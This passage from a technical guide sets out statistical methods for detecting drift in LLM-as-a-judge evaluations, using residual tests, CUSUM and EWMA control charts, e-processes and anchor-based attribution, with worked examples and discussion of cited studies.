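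Anchor items become less representative as the product changes. If a new model writes in a different style, a judge could become harsher on that style without changing its scores on last year's responses. Replacing perhaps a quarter of the set every few months keeps it current, provided the same judge scores the outgoing and incoming items in the same week. The original baseline should be kept, because a judge that drifts by 0.01 a month will probably pass every comparison with the previous month but will be 0.12 from its baseline after a year.

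An announced change of judge calls for a new baseline, ideally with both versions scoring all the anchors side by side. That may not be possible at short notice. During Sunkavalli's study, the provider withdrew access to Claude Sonnet 4 between two rounds of scoring, and none of the study's 12 fixed test essays received a score in the later round. Repeated baseline runs made in advance are then the only record of how the old judge scored.

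## Detecting judge drift from residuals against trusted labels

Rescoring an anchor set shows whether the judge has changed, but not whether this week's calibrated average is still right. For that a team needs new trusted labels on live rows. Write y for a row's trusted label and f for its calibrated value. Because averages add, over all the rows in a time window

mean of y − mean of f = mean of (y − f).

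The left side is the error in the calibrated average, and the right side is the mean residual. Testing whether the mean residual is zero therefore tests whether the evaluation is biased, regardless of the judge's faults or what has changed. The judge may be wrong about many individual responses and still pass this test if its errors average out.

The labeled responses must be a random sample of those in the window. If reviewers label mostly responses that users complained about, the mean residual will probably be negative even if the judge has not drifted.

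### Testing one window

Landesberg and Narayan apply a one-sample t-test to the new labels from each model configuration and recommend the same test for time windows. Suppose 100 labels from this week have a mean residual of −0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The standard error is 0.2/√100 = 0.02, so t is −2.5 and the p-value is 0.014. The calibrated average is probably about 0.05 too high.

This calculation treats the calibration function as exact. If the team fitted it to m₀ earlier labels with the same scatter, the standard error is closer to

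0.2 × √(1/100 + 1/m₀).

It is 0.022 with 600 earlier labels, which hardly matters, but with only 100 it is 0.028 and the p-value rises to 0.08. Landesberg and Narayan recommend adding this uncertainty to the test with the leave-one-group-out refits they use for their standard errors.

### Results on chat and code

In their main benchmark, Landesberg and Narayan tested four configurations and required a p-value below 0.0125 to fail one, which allowed for the number of tests. Only the deliberately unhelpful configuration failed, with a mean residual of −0.31. They advise recalibrating or withholding a failed estimate rather than adding the mean residual to it, because that corrects only the average.

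A second experiment used 257 programming problems, with unit tests as the trusted labels. The judge, GPT-4o mini, predicted the probability that each program would pass. The calibration function came from GPT-4o's programs, 87.4% of which passed.

| Configuration | Pass rate | Difference from GPT-4o | Mean residual test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, expert prompt | 87.2% | −0.002 | passed |
| GPT-4o, minimal prompt | 87.4% | 0.000 | passed |
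| GPT-4o mini | 80.9% | −0.065 | failed, −0.065 (p = 0.006) |
| Deliberately buggy code | 56.0% | −0.314 | failed, −0.280 (p < 0.001) |

Landesberg and Narayan attribute that failure to self-preference, since GPT-4o mini was judging its own programs. Self-preference may have contributed, but a weak judge is enough to explain the result. The residual is the same size as the difference in pass rates, as it would be if the judge could not tell good code from bad. Such a judge would give every configuration an average calibrated value near 0.874, and its mean residual for GPT-4o mini would be −0.065 without any favouritism. On the buggy code, the judge registered only about 0.034 of a true difference of 0.314. Elsewhere in the paper, the sum of the judge's true positive and true negative rates on code correctness is only 0.05 higher than random guessing would give. The two passes are weak evidence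 too, because those configurations were about as good as the baseline and would have passed with almost any judge.

The same thing can happen in a production log. If a launch raises quality by 0.06 but the judge's scores do not rise, the mean residual will be +0.06 even though the judge has not changed. The test should fail in this case, because the calibrated average would miss the improvement.

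Landesberg and Narayan compared different configurations, not one system at different times, so their results do not show how often a calibration function goes out of date.

### How many labels the test needs

The formula for sizing an anchor set also gives the number of trusted labels needed. An 80% chance of detecting a shift of size δ requires about 7.85 × (σ/δ)² labels, where σ is now the standard deviation of the residuals. Landesberg and Narayan recommend 50 to 200 labels per configuration but do not report σ. The table uses an assumed σ of 0.2, as in the weekly test above.

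| Labels | Shift detected with 80% power | 95% interval for the mean residual |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.079 | ±0.055 |
| 100 | 0.056 | ±0.039 |
| 200 | 0.040 | ±0.028 |
| 785 | 0.020 | ±0.014 |

The recommended range is enough to detect a large drift in the judge, but not a drift of one or two percentage points, which is the size of difference many teams want to measure. Pass-or-fail labels make small drifts even harder to detect. If 90% of responses pass and the judge adds little information, σ is about 0.3, and detecting a shift of 0.02 takes nearly 1,800 labels.

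A test can therefore pass just because the sample was small. With 50 labels and σ at 0.2, a true shift of 0.04 would go undetected 71% of the time. A more informative approach is to set a tolerance in advance, say 0.05, and trust the calibration function only if the whole confidence interval lies within it. At this σ, 50 labels cannot meet that standard, because the interval is too wide even when the mean residual is exactly zero.

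*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes judges that Netflix uses to check short texts explaining why it recommends a title. Each week, at least three people rate each of about 300 texts, and the majority verdict is the trusted label. Netflix compares the judge's agreement with the majority to each rater's own agreement with it, rather than testing residuals. It raises an alert if the judge falls more than two standard deviations below the average rater. Raters also disagree more on difficult texts, which widens this margin, so the judge isn't penalised for a week of difficult texts.

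The band may be unsteady, however. If only three raters took part and their scores were roughly normal, the estimated standard deviation would be less than half its true value about 22% of the time. The judge stayed within the band throughout the five-week trial, so we can't tell from it how quickly the rule would catch real drift. The weekly sample is also skewed toward newer titles and drawn separately from texts that the judge passed, sent back for revision or rejected. To estimate the mean residual for all texts from such a sample, a team would have to weight each label by the inverse of its chance of selection.

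### Charts that accumulate evidence

At ten labels a day, a weekly test has 70 labels and would detect a shift of 0.03 in only about one week in four. Each test uses only that week's labels, so months of slightly negative residuals might never cause an alarm. Rerunning an ordinary 5% test after every new label would not control false alarms, as Li notes. *Control charts*, which factories use to monitor production, accumulate evidence over time and have limits designed for continuous use. Landesberg and Narayan suggest using CUSUM and EWMA charts for residuals but did not test either.

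The *CUSUM*, or cumulative sum chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, works like the sequential rank chart in the previous section. Divide each residual by σ to get a standardised value zₜ, and start two sums at zero:

upper sum: Uₜ = max(0, Uₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k)

lower sum: Dₜ = max(0, Dₜ₋₁ − zₜ − k).

The chart raises an alarm when either sum exceeds a limit h. The allowance k makes both sums tend to fall back towards zero while the mean residual is zero. A lenient judge produces negative residuals, which raise the lower sum.

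The *EWMA*, or exponentially weighted moving average, is

Eₜ = λzₜ + (1 − λ)Eₜ₋₁, with E₀ = 0.

For independent residuals with unit variance, the standard deviation of their exponentially weighted moving average approaches √(λ/(2 − λ)), and the alarm limit is a multiple of that value. With λ = 0.1 and a multiple of 2.8, the limit is 0.64.

Suppose σ is 0.2 and the judge becomes more lenient after the fourth label, so that the mean residual falls from 0 to −0.20. The table shows how both charts respond, with k = 0.5 and h = 5 for the CUSUM.

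| Label | Residual | z | Lower sum | EWMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.10 | +0.5 | 0.0 | +0.05 |
| 2 | −0.16 | −0.8 | 0.3 | −0.04 |
| 3 | +0.04 | +0.2 | 0.0 | −0.01 |
| 4 | −0.06 | −0.3 | 0.0 | −0.04 |
| 5 | −0.22 | −1.1 | 0.6 | −0.15 |
| 6 | −0.30 | −1.5 | 1.6 | −0.28 |
| 7 | −0.04 | −0.2 | 1.3 | −0.27 |
| 8 | −0.38 | −1.9 | 2.7 | −0.44 |
| 9 | −0.18 | −0.9 | 3.1 | −0.48 |
| 10 | −0.26 | −1.3 | 3.9 | −0.56 |
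| 11 | −0.10 | −0.5 | 3.9 | −0.56 |
| 12 | −0.40 | −2.0 | 5.4 | −0.70 |

At label 8, for example, the lower sum is 1.3 + 1.9 − 0.5 = 2.7. The upper sum stays at zero. Both charts raise an alarm at label 12, eight labels after the change, although no single residual is more than two standard deviations from zero. The lower sum was last zero at label 4, which is a natural estimate of when the change happened.

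The *Page–Hinkley test* is a CUSUM that compares each value with the running average z̄ₜ instead of a fixed target. For a downward shift it computes

mₜ = mₜ₋₁ + (z̄ₜ − zₜ − k)

and raises an alarm when mₜ exceeds its lowest value so far by more than h. This is useful for a series whose normal level is unknown, such as raw judge scores. For residuals the normal level is zero, and replacing it with an average throws information away. On the twelve residuals above, the Page–Hinkley statistic never exceeds 0.81, because the running average follows the shift down. After several hundred stable labels the average would move slowly and the test would behave much like the CUSUM. But if the calibration function was wrong from the first day, the test would treat that error as normal.

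More elaborate charts seem to add little. *A Critique of a Variety of "Memory-Based" Process Monitoring Methods* (2021) compared the standard CUSUM and EWMA with versions that add rules about successive points near the limit. It found no convincing reason to abandon the CUSUM with k = 0.5, and an EWMA with λ = 0.1 detected shifts faster than the version with an added rule.

### Average run length and delay

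The *average run length* is the mean number of observations before a chart raises an alarm. It should be long when nothing has changed and short after a shift. JMP's *Using ARL (Average Run Length) to determine the performance*, a guide from a statistics software maker, gives these values for a CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5. The other columns assume a σ of 0.2 and ten labels a day.

| Shift in standard deviations | Mean residual | Average labels before an alarm | Days |
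|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 465 | 46 |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 139 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 38 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 0.15 | 17 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 10.4 | 1 |

If false alarms occur every 465 labels on average, the chance of at least one in a month of 300 labels is nearly a half, because run lengths vary roughly like the waiting time for a rare event. Raising h from 5 to 7 reduces false alarms to about one a year, but increases the average delay from about 10 to 14 labels for a shift of 0.20, and from 38 to 67 for a shift of 0.10. With k = 0.5, each extra unit of h multiplies the time between false alarms by nearly three and adds only about two labels to the delay for a shift of one standard deviation, so a fairly high limit is usually worth the longer delay.

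The allowance k determines which size of shift the chart detects fastest. The standard rule is to set k to half the shift of interest (Bourazas 2026, in *Statistical Process Control*). A shift of 0.06 is 0.3 standard deviations, so k should be 0.15. To keep the false alarm rate unchanged, h must then be about 11.7. This chart would detect the shift after 64 labels on average, compared with about 103 for the common default of k = 0.5.

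These figures assume that residuals are normal and have a mean of zero before the drift, and real residuals may meet neither condition. A response with a calibrated value of 0.9 can have a residual as low as −0.9 but no higher than +0.1, so logs of mostly good responses tend to have a long tail of negative residuals. *Distribution-free cumulative sum control charts using bootstrap-based control limits* (2009) reports simulations in which the conventional CUSUM's run length without a shift was far longer than intended on right-skewed data, and some nonparametric charts gave false alarms much too often on left-skewed data. Calibration error can also move the mean away from zero. A calibration function fitted to only 50 labels would typically be off by about 0.028, enough to cut the average run length from 465 to about 280.

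### Dependent residuals

Positive dependence makes runs of residuals with the same sign more common, and these runs trigger false drift alarms on a chart. Suppose a team charts the mean of each day's ten residuals and divides it by 0.2/√10, or 0.063, as if the ten were independent. With a within-day correlation of 0.02, the design effect is 1.18 and the true standard deviation of the daily mean is 9% larger. This reduces the average time between false alarms from 465 days to about 230. With a correlation of 0.1, the average time falls to about 53 days.

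Dependence between days has a similar effect. If the daily means follow an autoregressive series with φ = 0.5, an EWMA with λ = 0.1 has a standard deviation 1.6 times what it would be if the days were independent, so a limit set at 2.8 standard deviations is actually at only 1.7.

Research on factory data reached the same conclusion long ago. *Modified Mixed Exponentially Weighted Moving Average-Cumulative Sum Control Charts for Autocorrelated Process* cites 1970s work by Johnson and Bagshaw showing that the CUSUM is not robust to dependence, and warns that even weak correlation harms standard charts. *EWMA and CUSUM Control Charts in the Presence of Correlation* (1997) found that correlation significantly affects both charts, and provides design tables for autoregressive data with added noise. *Control Charts in the Presence of Data Correlation*, however, found the EWMA's ability to detect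 a shift quite robust to correlation. But a chart that detects shifts well may still give too many false alarms.

The simplest remedy is to chart daily means and estimate their standard deviation from the daily means themselves, over a period when the team believes nothing changed. This accounts for any dependence within a day. With ten labels a day and a correlation of 0.02, a CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5 would detect a shift of 0.06 in about 13 days, with a false alarm every 465 days. The stable period needs to be fairly long, because a standard deviation estimated from thirty days is typically wrong by about 13%. If it is 13% too low, false alarms come every 150 days or so.

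When days depend on one another, the team can model the dependence and chart the model's prediction errors, called *innovations*. With φ = 0.5, the innovation is today's mean residual minus half of yesterday's. *Distribution-free cumulative sum control charts using bootstrap-based control limits* applies this approach to aluminium smelting data, using an autoregression with several lags. Innovations are nearly independent, so the standard limits apply, but charting them weakens the signal. After a lasting shift, yesterday's mean has shifted too, so subtracting half of it removes half of the shift. A shift of one standard deviation in the daily means becomes 0.58 standard deviations in the innovations, and the average detection delay rises from about 10 days to between 25 and 30. The team should fit φ before monitoring starts, because any drift in the data used for fitting would be modelled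 as dependence.

A third option keeps the original residuals and changes the limit. *Nonparametric monitoring of sunspot number observations* (2021) sets it by block bootstrap:

1. Draw blocks from a stable period and join them into a long artificial series.
2. Run the CUSUM on the series and record when it raises an alarm.
3. Repeat many times and average the run lengths.
4. Raise h if the average is below the target, lower it if the average is above, and start again.

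This requires no model of the dependence and allows for skewed residuals. But a limit meant to allow one false alarm a year depends on rare runs of bad days, and a stable period of a few weeks may not contain any.

### What a zero mean can hide

Suppose half of all requests concern code, where the mean residual is +0.08, and half are ordinary conversation, where it is −0.08. The overall mean residual is zero, so the average score is correct. But the evaluation understates quality on code and overstates it on conversation, which would mislead a team using it to decide where to invest. If code later grows to 70% of requests, the mean residual rises to +0.032 even though the judge has not changed.

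Checking each tenth of the score range, as Landesberg and Narayan suggest, or each kind of request can reveal errors that cancel out overall, but it leaves few labels in each group. If 200 labels are divided equally into ten groups and σ is 0.2, each group of 20 has 80% power only for shifts of 0.125 or more. A few broad groups, chosen in advance, are more practical.

The mean residual can also stay at zero after the judge stops working. If the judge starts assigning its usual scores to responses at random, the average calibrated value does not change, so neither does the mean residual. But if the standard deviation is 0.25 for the labels and 0.15 for the calibrated values, the standard deviation of the residuals rises from 0.20 to 0.29. A second chart, of squared residuals, would detect this increase.

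At Netflix, the weekly human review repeatedly found faults that did not show up in the agreement scores. Some texts met every criterion but still read oddly. Others compared two stand-up comedy specials that shared surface labels but came from very different cultural contexts. When such a pattern recurs, the company's experts revise the labelling guidelines and then retune the judges to match.

### What a nonzero mean can come from

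Any of the four factors that shape a log could produce a mean residual of −0.06: a more lenient judge, a new response style that the judge overrates, more of the requests whose labels the calibration function always overestimated, or stricter reviewers.

*PromptOps* (2026) defines judge drift as a fixed judge's loss of agreement with human evaluation when the requests or responses it evaluates change. This definition is wider than one limited to changes in the judge itself, and it suits a team that only wants to know when to recalibrate. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes a similarly practical method, which combines a few true labels with many synthetic ones to track a deployed model's error rate.

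The right fix for a shift in the residuals depends on its cause. Recalibration is reasonable after a judge version change, but after a change in labelling standards it would make this month's average incomparable with last month's. Residuals alone cannot distinguish these causes, but rescoring the anchors would show whether the judge has changed.

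## Telling a changed judge from a changed system

When live scores fall, a team has to decide whether to roll back the product or recalibrate the judge. Comparing the live scores with the rescored anchors can help identify the cause. But teams check this comparison every day or after every row, and an ordinary significance test does not account for repeated checks.

### The cost of repeated looks

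A 5% test has a false alarm rate of 5% for a single look. GLIDE's *Monitors*, a documentation page for a Python library that estimates AI metrics from a few human labels and many proxy labels, gives the probability of at least one false alarm in t tests as

1 − (1 − α)ᵗ.

With α = 0.05 and a test on fresh data every week, the probability of at least one false alarm is 40% after ten weeks and 93% after a year. If a team reruns the test after every new row, successive tests share most of their data, so the probability grows more slowly per test, but it still approaches one.

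GLIDE's *Scientific Validity of PPI Mean Monitoring* measures false alarms on 250 simulated streams, each with 100 batches and 40 human labels per batch. The error rate was constant at 0.30 and the alarm threshold was 0.35, so any alarm was false. The allowed probability of a false alarm over the whole stream was 20%. When an ordinary confidence interval was checked after every batch, the false alarm rate exceeded that limit before the last batch. Two monitors designed for continuous checking almost never raised a false alarm.

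### Evidence as betting wealth

An *e-process* measures evidence in a form that a team can check after every row. Imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and repeatedly bets against a null hypothesis, for example that the judge has not changed. Each bet multiplies the gambler's wealth by a factor that cannot be negative. If the null hypothesis is true, the expected factor is at most one, given everything seen so far, so the gambler cannot expect to make a profit. *Ville's inequality* limits the chance of a lucky streak:

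P(wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

A team that sets α at 0.05 raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 20. The probability of a false alarm is at most 5% for as long as the monitor runs, however often the team looks. Markov's inequality gives the same bound at one fixed time, and *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) describes Ville's inequality as its extension to all times at once. According to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), Jean Ville published the result in 1939 and called it the theorem of gamblers' ruin. Some null hypotheses cover many distributions, such as all those with a mean quality of at least 0.65. *E-values as statistical evidence* (2026) explains that an e-process for such a hypothesis is the smallest wealth across separate games, one against each distribution.

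Li applies this to anchors with human labels. At regular intervals the current judge rescores one anchor, drawn at random. The difference between its score and the human label, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, is

g = (judge score − human label + 1)/2.

Write q for the average of g over the whole anchor set under the original judge. The wealth in a bet that the judge has become harsher is then multiplied by

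1 + λ(q − g),

where λ is the stake. A second process reverses the sign and bets that the judge has become more lenient. The stake may depend on earlier anchors but not on the current one, and it must be small enough that the factor never turns negative.

Suppose the original judge scored anchors 0.04 above the human labels on average, so q is 0.52, and the stake stays at 1.5. A harsher judge might produce these results:

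| Anchor | Human label | Judge score | g | Factor | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 1.03 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.84 | 1.06 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 1.22 | 1.29 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.250 | 1.41 | 1.81 |

If the judge had not changed, g would average 0.52 over random draws and the expected factor would be one, whatever the stake. This holds even if the scores are not normal or their variance changes. Li runs ten processes, one for each direction on each of the five rubrics. To keep their combined false alarm probability at 10%, Li waits until one of them reaches 100, so the wealth of 1.81 is far from an alarm.

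For a small shift δ, and with the best stake known in advance, the number of rescored anchors needed to reach 100 is roughly

2 ln(100) × (s/δ)² = 9.2 × (s/δ)²,

where s is the standard deviation of the difference between judge score and human label. If s is 0.25, a shift of 0.15 takes about 26 anchors and a shift of 0.07 about 117.

### Two monitors and a guard window

In Li's system, a cheap judge scores every live item and a stronger judge scores a random 30% of them. The *main monitor* treats the stronger judge's scores as trusted labels and uses the cheap judge's scores to reduce noise. It runs a separate e-process for each combination of rubric and topic to test whether mean quality has fallen more than 0.05 below its healthy level. Splitting by topic matters because a failure confined to one topic barely changes the overall average. In one of Li's tests, a monitor that pooled the topics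 never detected a mild failure of this kind.

The weakness of this design is that the stronger judge can also change. If it becomes harsher, the main monitor will read the lower scores as a fall in quality. The anchors are there to catch this. Li combines the two alarms with a *guard window* of W items:

- The verdict is "judge" if the anchors raise an alarm at any time before the main monitor does, or up to W items after it. It is also "judge" if only the anchors raise an alarm.
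- The verdict is "system" if the main monitor raises an alarm and the anchors do not follow within W items.
- The verdict is "none" if neither raises an alarm.

A product failure cannot change the anchor scores. So when only the product has changed, the probability of a "judge" verdict is at most the anchors' false alarm probability, which Li sets at 10%.

Li tested the system on two public datasets with human ratings, each with 1,498 items. HelpSteer2 contains chatbot responses on six topics, rated on five rubrics. TL;DR contains summaries of Reddit posts from five groups of forums, rated on four rubrics. Each simulated stream had 1,200 items, with any change at item 300, and Li repeated most conditions with 60 random seeds. The featured setup had 200 anchors and rescored one of them for every five live items.

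The original stronger judge was Gemini 3.1 Pro. Li changed it in two realistic ways, either replacing it with Gemini 3.5 Flash or keeping the model but using a stricter prompt with an instruction to choose the lower score when in doubt. The table shows how much each change moved the average score on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Dataset and rubric | New model | Stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, helpfulness | +0.064 | −0.152 |
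| HelpSteer2, correctness | −0.008 | −0.120 |
| HelpSteer2, coherence | +0.022 | −0.092 |
| HelpSteer2, complexity | +0.050 | −0.043 |
| HelpSteer2, verbosity | +0.072 | +0.025 |
| TL;DR, overall | +0.048 | −0.230 |
| TL;DR, accuracy | +0.031 | −0.097 |
| TL;DR, coverage | +0.071 | −0.193 |
| TL;DR, coherence | +0.037 | −0.134 |

The new model was slightly more lenient on every rubric except correctness. Switching from a Pro model to a Flash model is a larger change than most providers would make under one name, though Li calls it a silent version bump. Individual scores changed much more than the averages. On TL;DR's overall rubric, the stricter prompt left only 26% of scores unchanged.

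A third, artificial change lowered every score by 0.25 and added noise. Li simulated a failing product by replacing items in one topic with poor ones that the cheap judge overrated.

### Detecting the change

Li compared the anchor e-process with two older methods on the same anchor scores. The first was a z-test on a rolling window, rerun at the 5% level after every anchor. Li describes this as standard industry practice but cites no evidence. The second was the Page–Hinkley test, with its threshold set on 60 extra streams without drift. The table gives the percentage of runs with an alarm, and its last three columns appear to count only alarms after the change.

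| Dataset | Method | No drift | New model | Stricter prompt | Artificial change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | E-process | 3 | 97 | 97 | 97 |
| HelpSteer2 | Rolling z-test | 75 | 73 | 73 | 73 |
| HelpSteer2 | Page–Hinkley | 8 | 8 | 65 | 100 |
| TL;DR | E-process | 3 | 83 | 100 | 100 |
| TL;DR | Rolling z-test | 67 | 83 | 83 | 83 |
| TL;DR | Page–Hinkley | 3 | 40 | 100 | 100 |

The rolling z-test raised a false alarm in most streams without drift. On HelpSteer2, 16 of its 60 alarms came before the judge changed, and the other 44 give the 73% detection rate in the table. That rate is the same for all three changes because the test eventually raised an alarm in every run, so its alarms carry little information. The Page–Hinkley test raised few false alarms, but it detected the new model in only 8% of HelpSteer2 runs and 40% of TL;DR runs.

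When Li counts all alarms, the e-process detected the new model in 60 of 60 HelpSteer2 runs and 50 of 60 TL;DR runs. The median delay was 498 items (about 100 anchors) on HelpSteer2 and 555 items (about 111 anchors) on TL;DR. None of these runs ended in a "system" verdict, but this was partly guaranteed because the main monitor detects only falling scores, so a more lenient judge cannot set it off. A lenient judge could also hide a real fall in quality, so anchor alarms are worth investigating even when the live scores look healthy.

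The detection rate depended heavily on the number of anchors:

| Anchors | Live items per rescored anchor | Detected, HelpSteer2 | Detected, TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 7% | 7% |
| 150 | 8 | 62% | 38% |
| 200 | 5 | 100% | 83% |

Li changed the size of the set and the rescoring rate together, so the experiment does not separate their effects. The rate probably matters more, because the 900 items after the change allow 45 rescored anchors at the lowest rate and 180 at the highest, and the formula above suggests that detecting the largest shift, 0.072, takes about 110.

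A team might detect the change with fewer anchors by betting on the difference between each anchor's new and old scores. The human labels are the same before and after the change, so they cancel out of the average comparison. The difference between new and old scores also usually varies less than the difference between judge and human. On HelpSteer2's verbosity rubric, 37% of scores changed with the new model. If each moved by one step of 0.25, the differences would have a standard deviation of about 0.14, and roughly 32 anchors would be enough instead of 110. The human labels would still help the team decide whether the new judge is better or worse.

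### How scarce anchors blame the wrong part

A harsher judge lowers the live scores and the anchor scores at the same time, so the verdict depends on how quickly each monitor gathers enough evidence to raise an alarm. If the main monitor raises an alarm more than W items before the anchor monitor does, the team gets a "system" verdict even though the product has not changed.

This happened often when anchors were scarce. With one anchor for every 20 live items, the stronger judge scores about six live items for each anchor. In this setup, with 50 anchors and a guard window of 50 items, Li lowered all its scores by 0.25. The anchors typically took more than 400 items to raise an alarm, about 300 more than the main monitor. The verdict was "system" in 48 of 60 HelpSteer2 runs and 58 of 60 TL;DR runs, although only the judge had changed. With 200 anchors, rescored four times as often, the wrong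 verdicts fell to 0 and 5.

Improving the main monitor can therefore make attribution worse. In a smaller test with 30 seeds and the stricter prompt on HelpSteer2, Li kept the anchors fixed and had the stronger judge score more live items. The share of judge changes wrongly attributed to the system rose from 3% to 33%.

A wider guard window gives the anchors more time. The next table covers 120 runs per dataset with the stricter prompt and 200 anchors. The product also failed in half of these runs.

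| Guard window | Wrong "system" verdicts, HelpSteer2 | Wrong "system" verdicts, TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| 50 items | 29 | 5 |
| 150 items | 18 | 1 |
| 300 items | 10 | 0 |

At a width of 300 items, the rule attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 HelpSteer2 runs and all 120 TL;DR runs. (Li's abstract gives the TL;DR result as 240 of 240, but the results table has only 120 runs at each width.) The stricter prompt lowered scores more on TL;DR than on HelpSteer2, so the change showed up in the anchors sooner, after a median of 205 items rather than 370.

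When the judge and the product both change, Li counts "judge" as the correct answer, because the main monitor's evidence is no longer reliable. Half of the correct verdicts in these figures therefore came from runs in which the product had failed. After a "judge" verdict, a team still has to rescore recent live rows with a trusted judge to find out whether quality has fallen too.

The wider window did not reduce detection of real product failures. When only the product failed, the verdict was "system" in 41 of 60 HelpSteer2 runs and 56 of 60 TL;DR runs, and "judge" in two runs on each dataset. But a team has to wait for the window to close before it can trust a "system" verdict. At the running example's 200 rows a day, 300 items would take a day and a half.

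Detection also varied with the topic and rubric. In a test on HelpSteer2 with 20 seeds for each combination, the detection rate ranged from 0% to 100% and was lowest for mathematics questions and for the complexity and verbosity rubrics. When a run missed a failure, its result was "none".

Li estimates that the featured setup costs about 64% as much as scoring every live item with the stronger judge. At the prices in the paper, one call to that judge costs about $0.0016, so rescoring all 200 anchors once a day would cost about 31 cents. Most teams could afford that and avoid the scarce-anchor problem. The human labels probably cost more, but the team pays for them only once.

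### Where the verdict can fail

Li built every stream by sampling from the same 1,498 items and their stored scores, so the 60 seeds give 60 orderings of a single judge change. The artificial product failure on HelpSteer2 drew on a pool of only 21 poor responses. Every change was sudden and complete, whereas a provider might move traffic to a new judge over several days.

The simulation also leaves out the judge's own randomness. An unchanged judge always returns its stored score there, so Li's value of q is exact, but a live judge's scores vary between runs. If repeated scores for one response have a standard deviation of 0.1, the average score from a single run over 200 anchors would typically be off by 0.007. An e-process will eventually flag even a difference this small as a change. By the earlier formula, that would take about 11,500 anchors, or most of a year at 40 a day. Averaging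 several baseline runs would delay the false alarm.

Li sets the stake from the average of past results, so a long stable period pulls it towards zero, and it recovers slowly after a change. In Li's setup, the change came after only 60 rescored anchors. With a shift of 0.15 and a standard deviation of 0.25, an approximate calculation gives a delay of about 54 anchors before an alarm in that setup. After a stable year with 40 anchors a day, the delay would be about 620 anchors, or 16 days. Setting the stake from recent anchors would shorten the delay without raising the false alarm rate, because Ville's inequality holds for any stake that depends only on the past.

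Human labels can also become outdated. Suppose reviewers now expect answers to mention a new regulation, and a provider updates the judge to expect it too. The anchors will trigger an alarm because the judge has changed, but the new scores may be better than the old ones. Li recommends relabelling the anchors periodically.

The most serious gap is that the anchors do not represent every request. Rescoring old anchors cannot reveal the kind of drift that *PromptOps* studies, in which the requests change and the judge does not. If the judge is too harsh on the new requests, the main monitor may raise an alarm alone, and the verdict will be "system" even though people would rate the responses as highly as before. A judge update that affects only a few topics is also hard to detect, because Li pools the anchors across topics. A "system" verdict therefore means only that the anchors showed no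 change in the judge. New human labels on the affected live rows, like the weekly sample at Netflix, would show whether the responses got worse.

Teams that maintain a judge often change it deliberately. *PromptOps* revises the judge's prompt automatically, at up to six points in a stream of 500 items. At Netflix, Kong and colleagues retune the judge after a drift alarm, review the new rubric by hand before using it, and keep the old one in case they need to revert. If a team doesn't set a new baseline after each revision, the anchor check will flag the deliberate change as drift.

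### Dependent traffic

Dependence between rows threatens the main monitor much more than the anchors. Ville's inequality requires that each bet be fair given everything seen so far. The anchors meet this condition while the judge is unchanged, because each one is a fresh random draw whatever users are doing. Live rows may not meet it, because during a burst of hard requests the team can predict from the last few rows that the next will probably score low too.

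A burst of hard requests can produce a verdict of "system" when the system has not changed. Suppose one process in the main monitor bets that quality is below 0.65 and raises an alarm when its wealth reaches 300, as on HelpSteer2. If a customer sends a batch of unusually hard requests and the responses all score 0.50, a stake of 1 multiplies the wealth by 1.15 at each sampled row, raising it from 1 to 308 after 41 rows. Quality on those rows was low, but the system's long-run average could still be above 0.65. The anchors would correctly show no change in the judge, so the verdict would be "system". Li's streams contain no such bursts.

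One remedy is to bet once per group of dependent rows. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Linear Models with Clustered Outcomes* (Lindon, 2026) derives tests that update only after each completed group, such as all the rows from one user. As with cluster-robust standard errors, the groups must be independent of one another. In a production log, it is hard to tell when a user's group is complete because they may return next week. Grouping by user and day would give faster updates, but it would require each user's days to be independent of one another.

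Another remedy uses the long-run variance. Ge and Liu (2026), in *Time-Uniform Dependent Central Limit Theory*, point out that the closest earlier theory covers independent data but excludes ordinary autoregressive series. They derive intervals for a running mean that remain valid at all times, at least in long series:

mean ± σ̂ × √[ (tρ² + 1)/(t²ρ²) × ln((tρ² + 1)/α²) ].

Here t is the number of observations, σ̂² is an estimate of the long-run variance, and ρ is a constant that determines when the interval is tightest. If a team chooses ρ to make the interval tightest on day 60, the 95% interval on that day is about 55% wider than an ordinary one. In the running example with dependent days, where the correct standard error was 0.0070, the interval would be ±0.021 instead of ±0.014.

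The method needs a good estimate of the long-run variance, which 60 days of data seldom provide. Ge and Liu also assume there are no lasting shifts in the mean, such as a launch that affects a fixed share of the log, because these distort the variance estimate. The intervals therefore suit a system whose average is nearly constant, and a team would have to start a new series after each launch.

### Monitoring with few live labels or none

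If people label some live rows in every period, a monitor can track quality without depending on the judge staying the same. This approach began with *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021), in which Podkopaev and Ramdas raise an alarm only when they are confident that a model's error rate has risen by more than a set tolerance. Their confidence bounds hold at all times, so the team can check them after every label.

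*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* averages labels from another model and corrects that average with true labels, as Landesberg and Narayan's residual correction does. The true labels come from the same period, so a change in the other model adds noise but no bias. The attribution problem then applies only to the true labels. If those come from a stronger judge, as in Li's main monitor, a change in that judge will still look like a change in the system.

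In one test, a small Qwen model answered questions that became harder after step 200. Each step had one true label and 15 unlabelled questions. The average error since the start passed the allowed level at step 280. The method, which also uses predicted labels, raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 for true labels alone. The alarm came earlier when the predicted labels were more accurate, at about step 450 with labels from GPT-4.1. The method's guarantee requires independent rows but allows their distribution to change over time.

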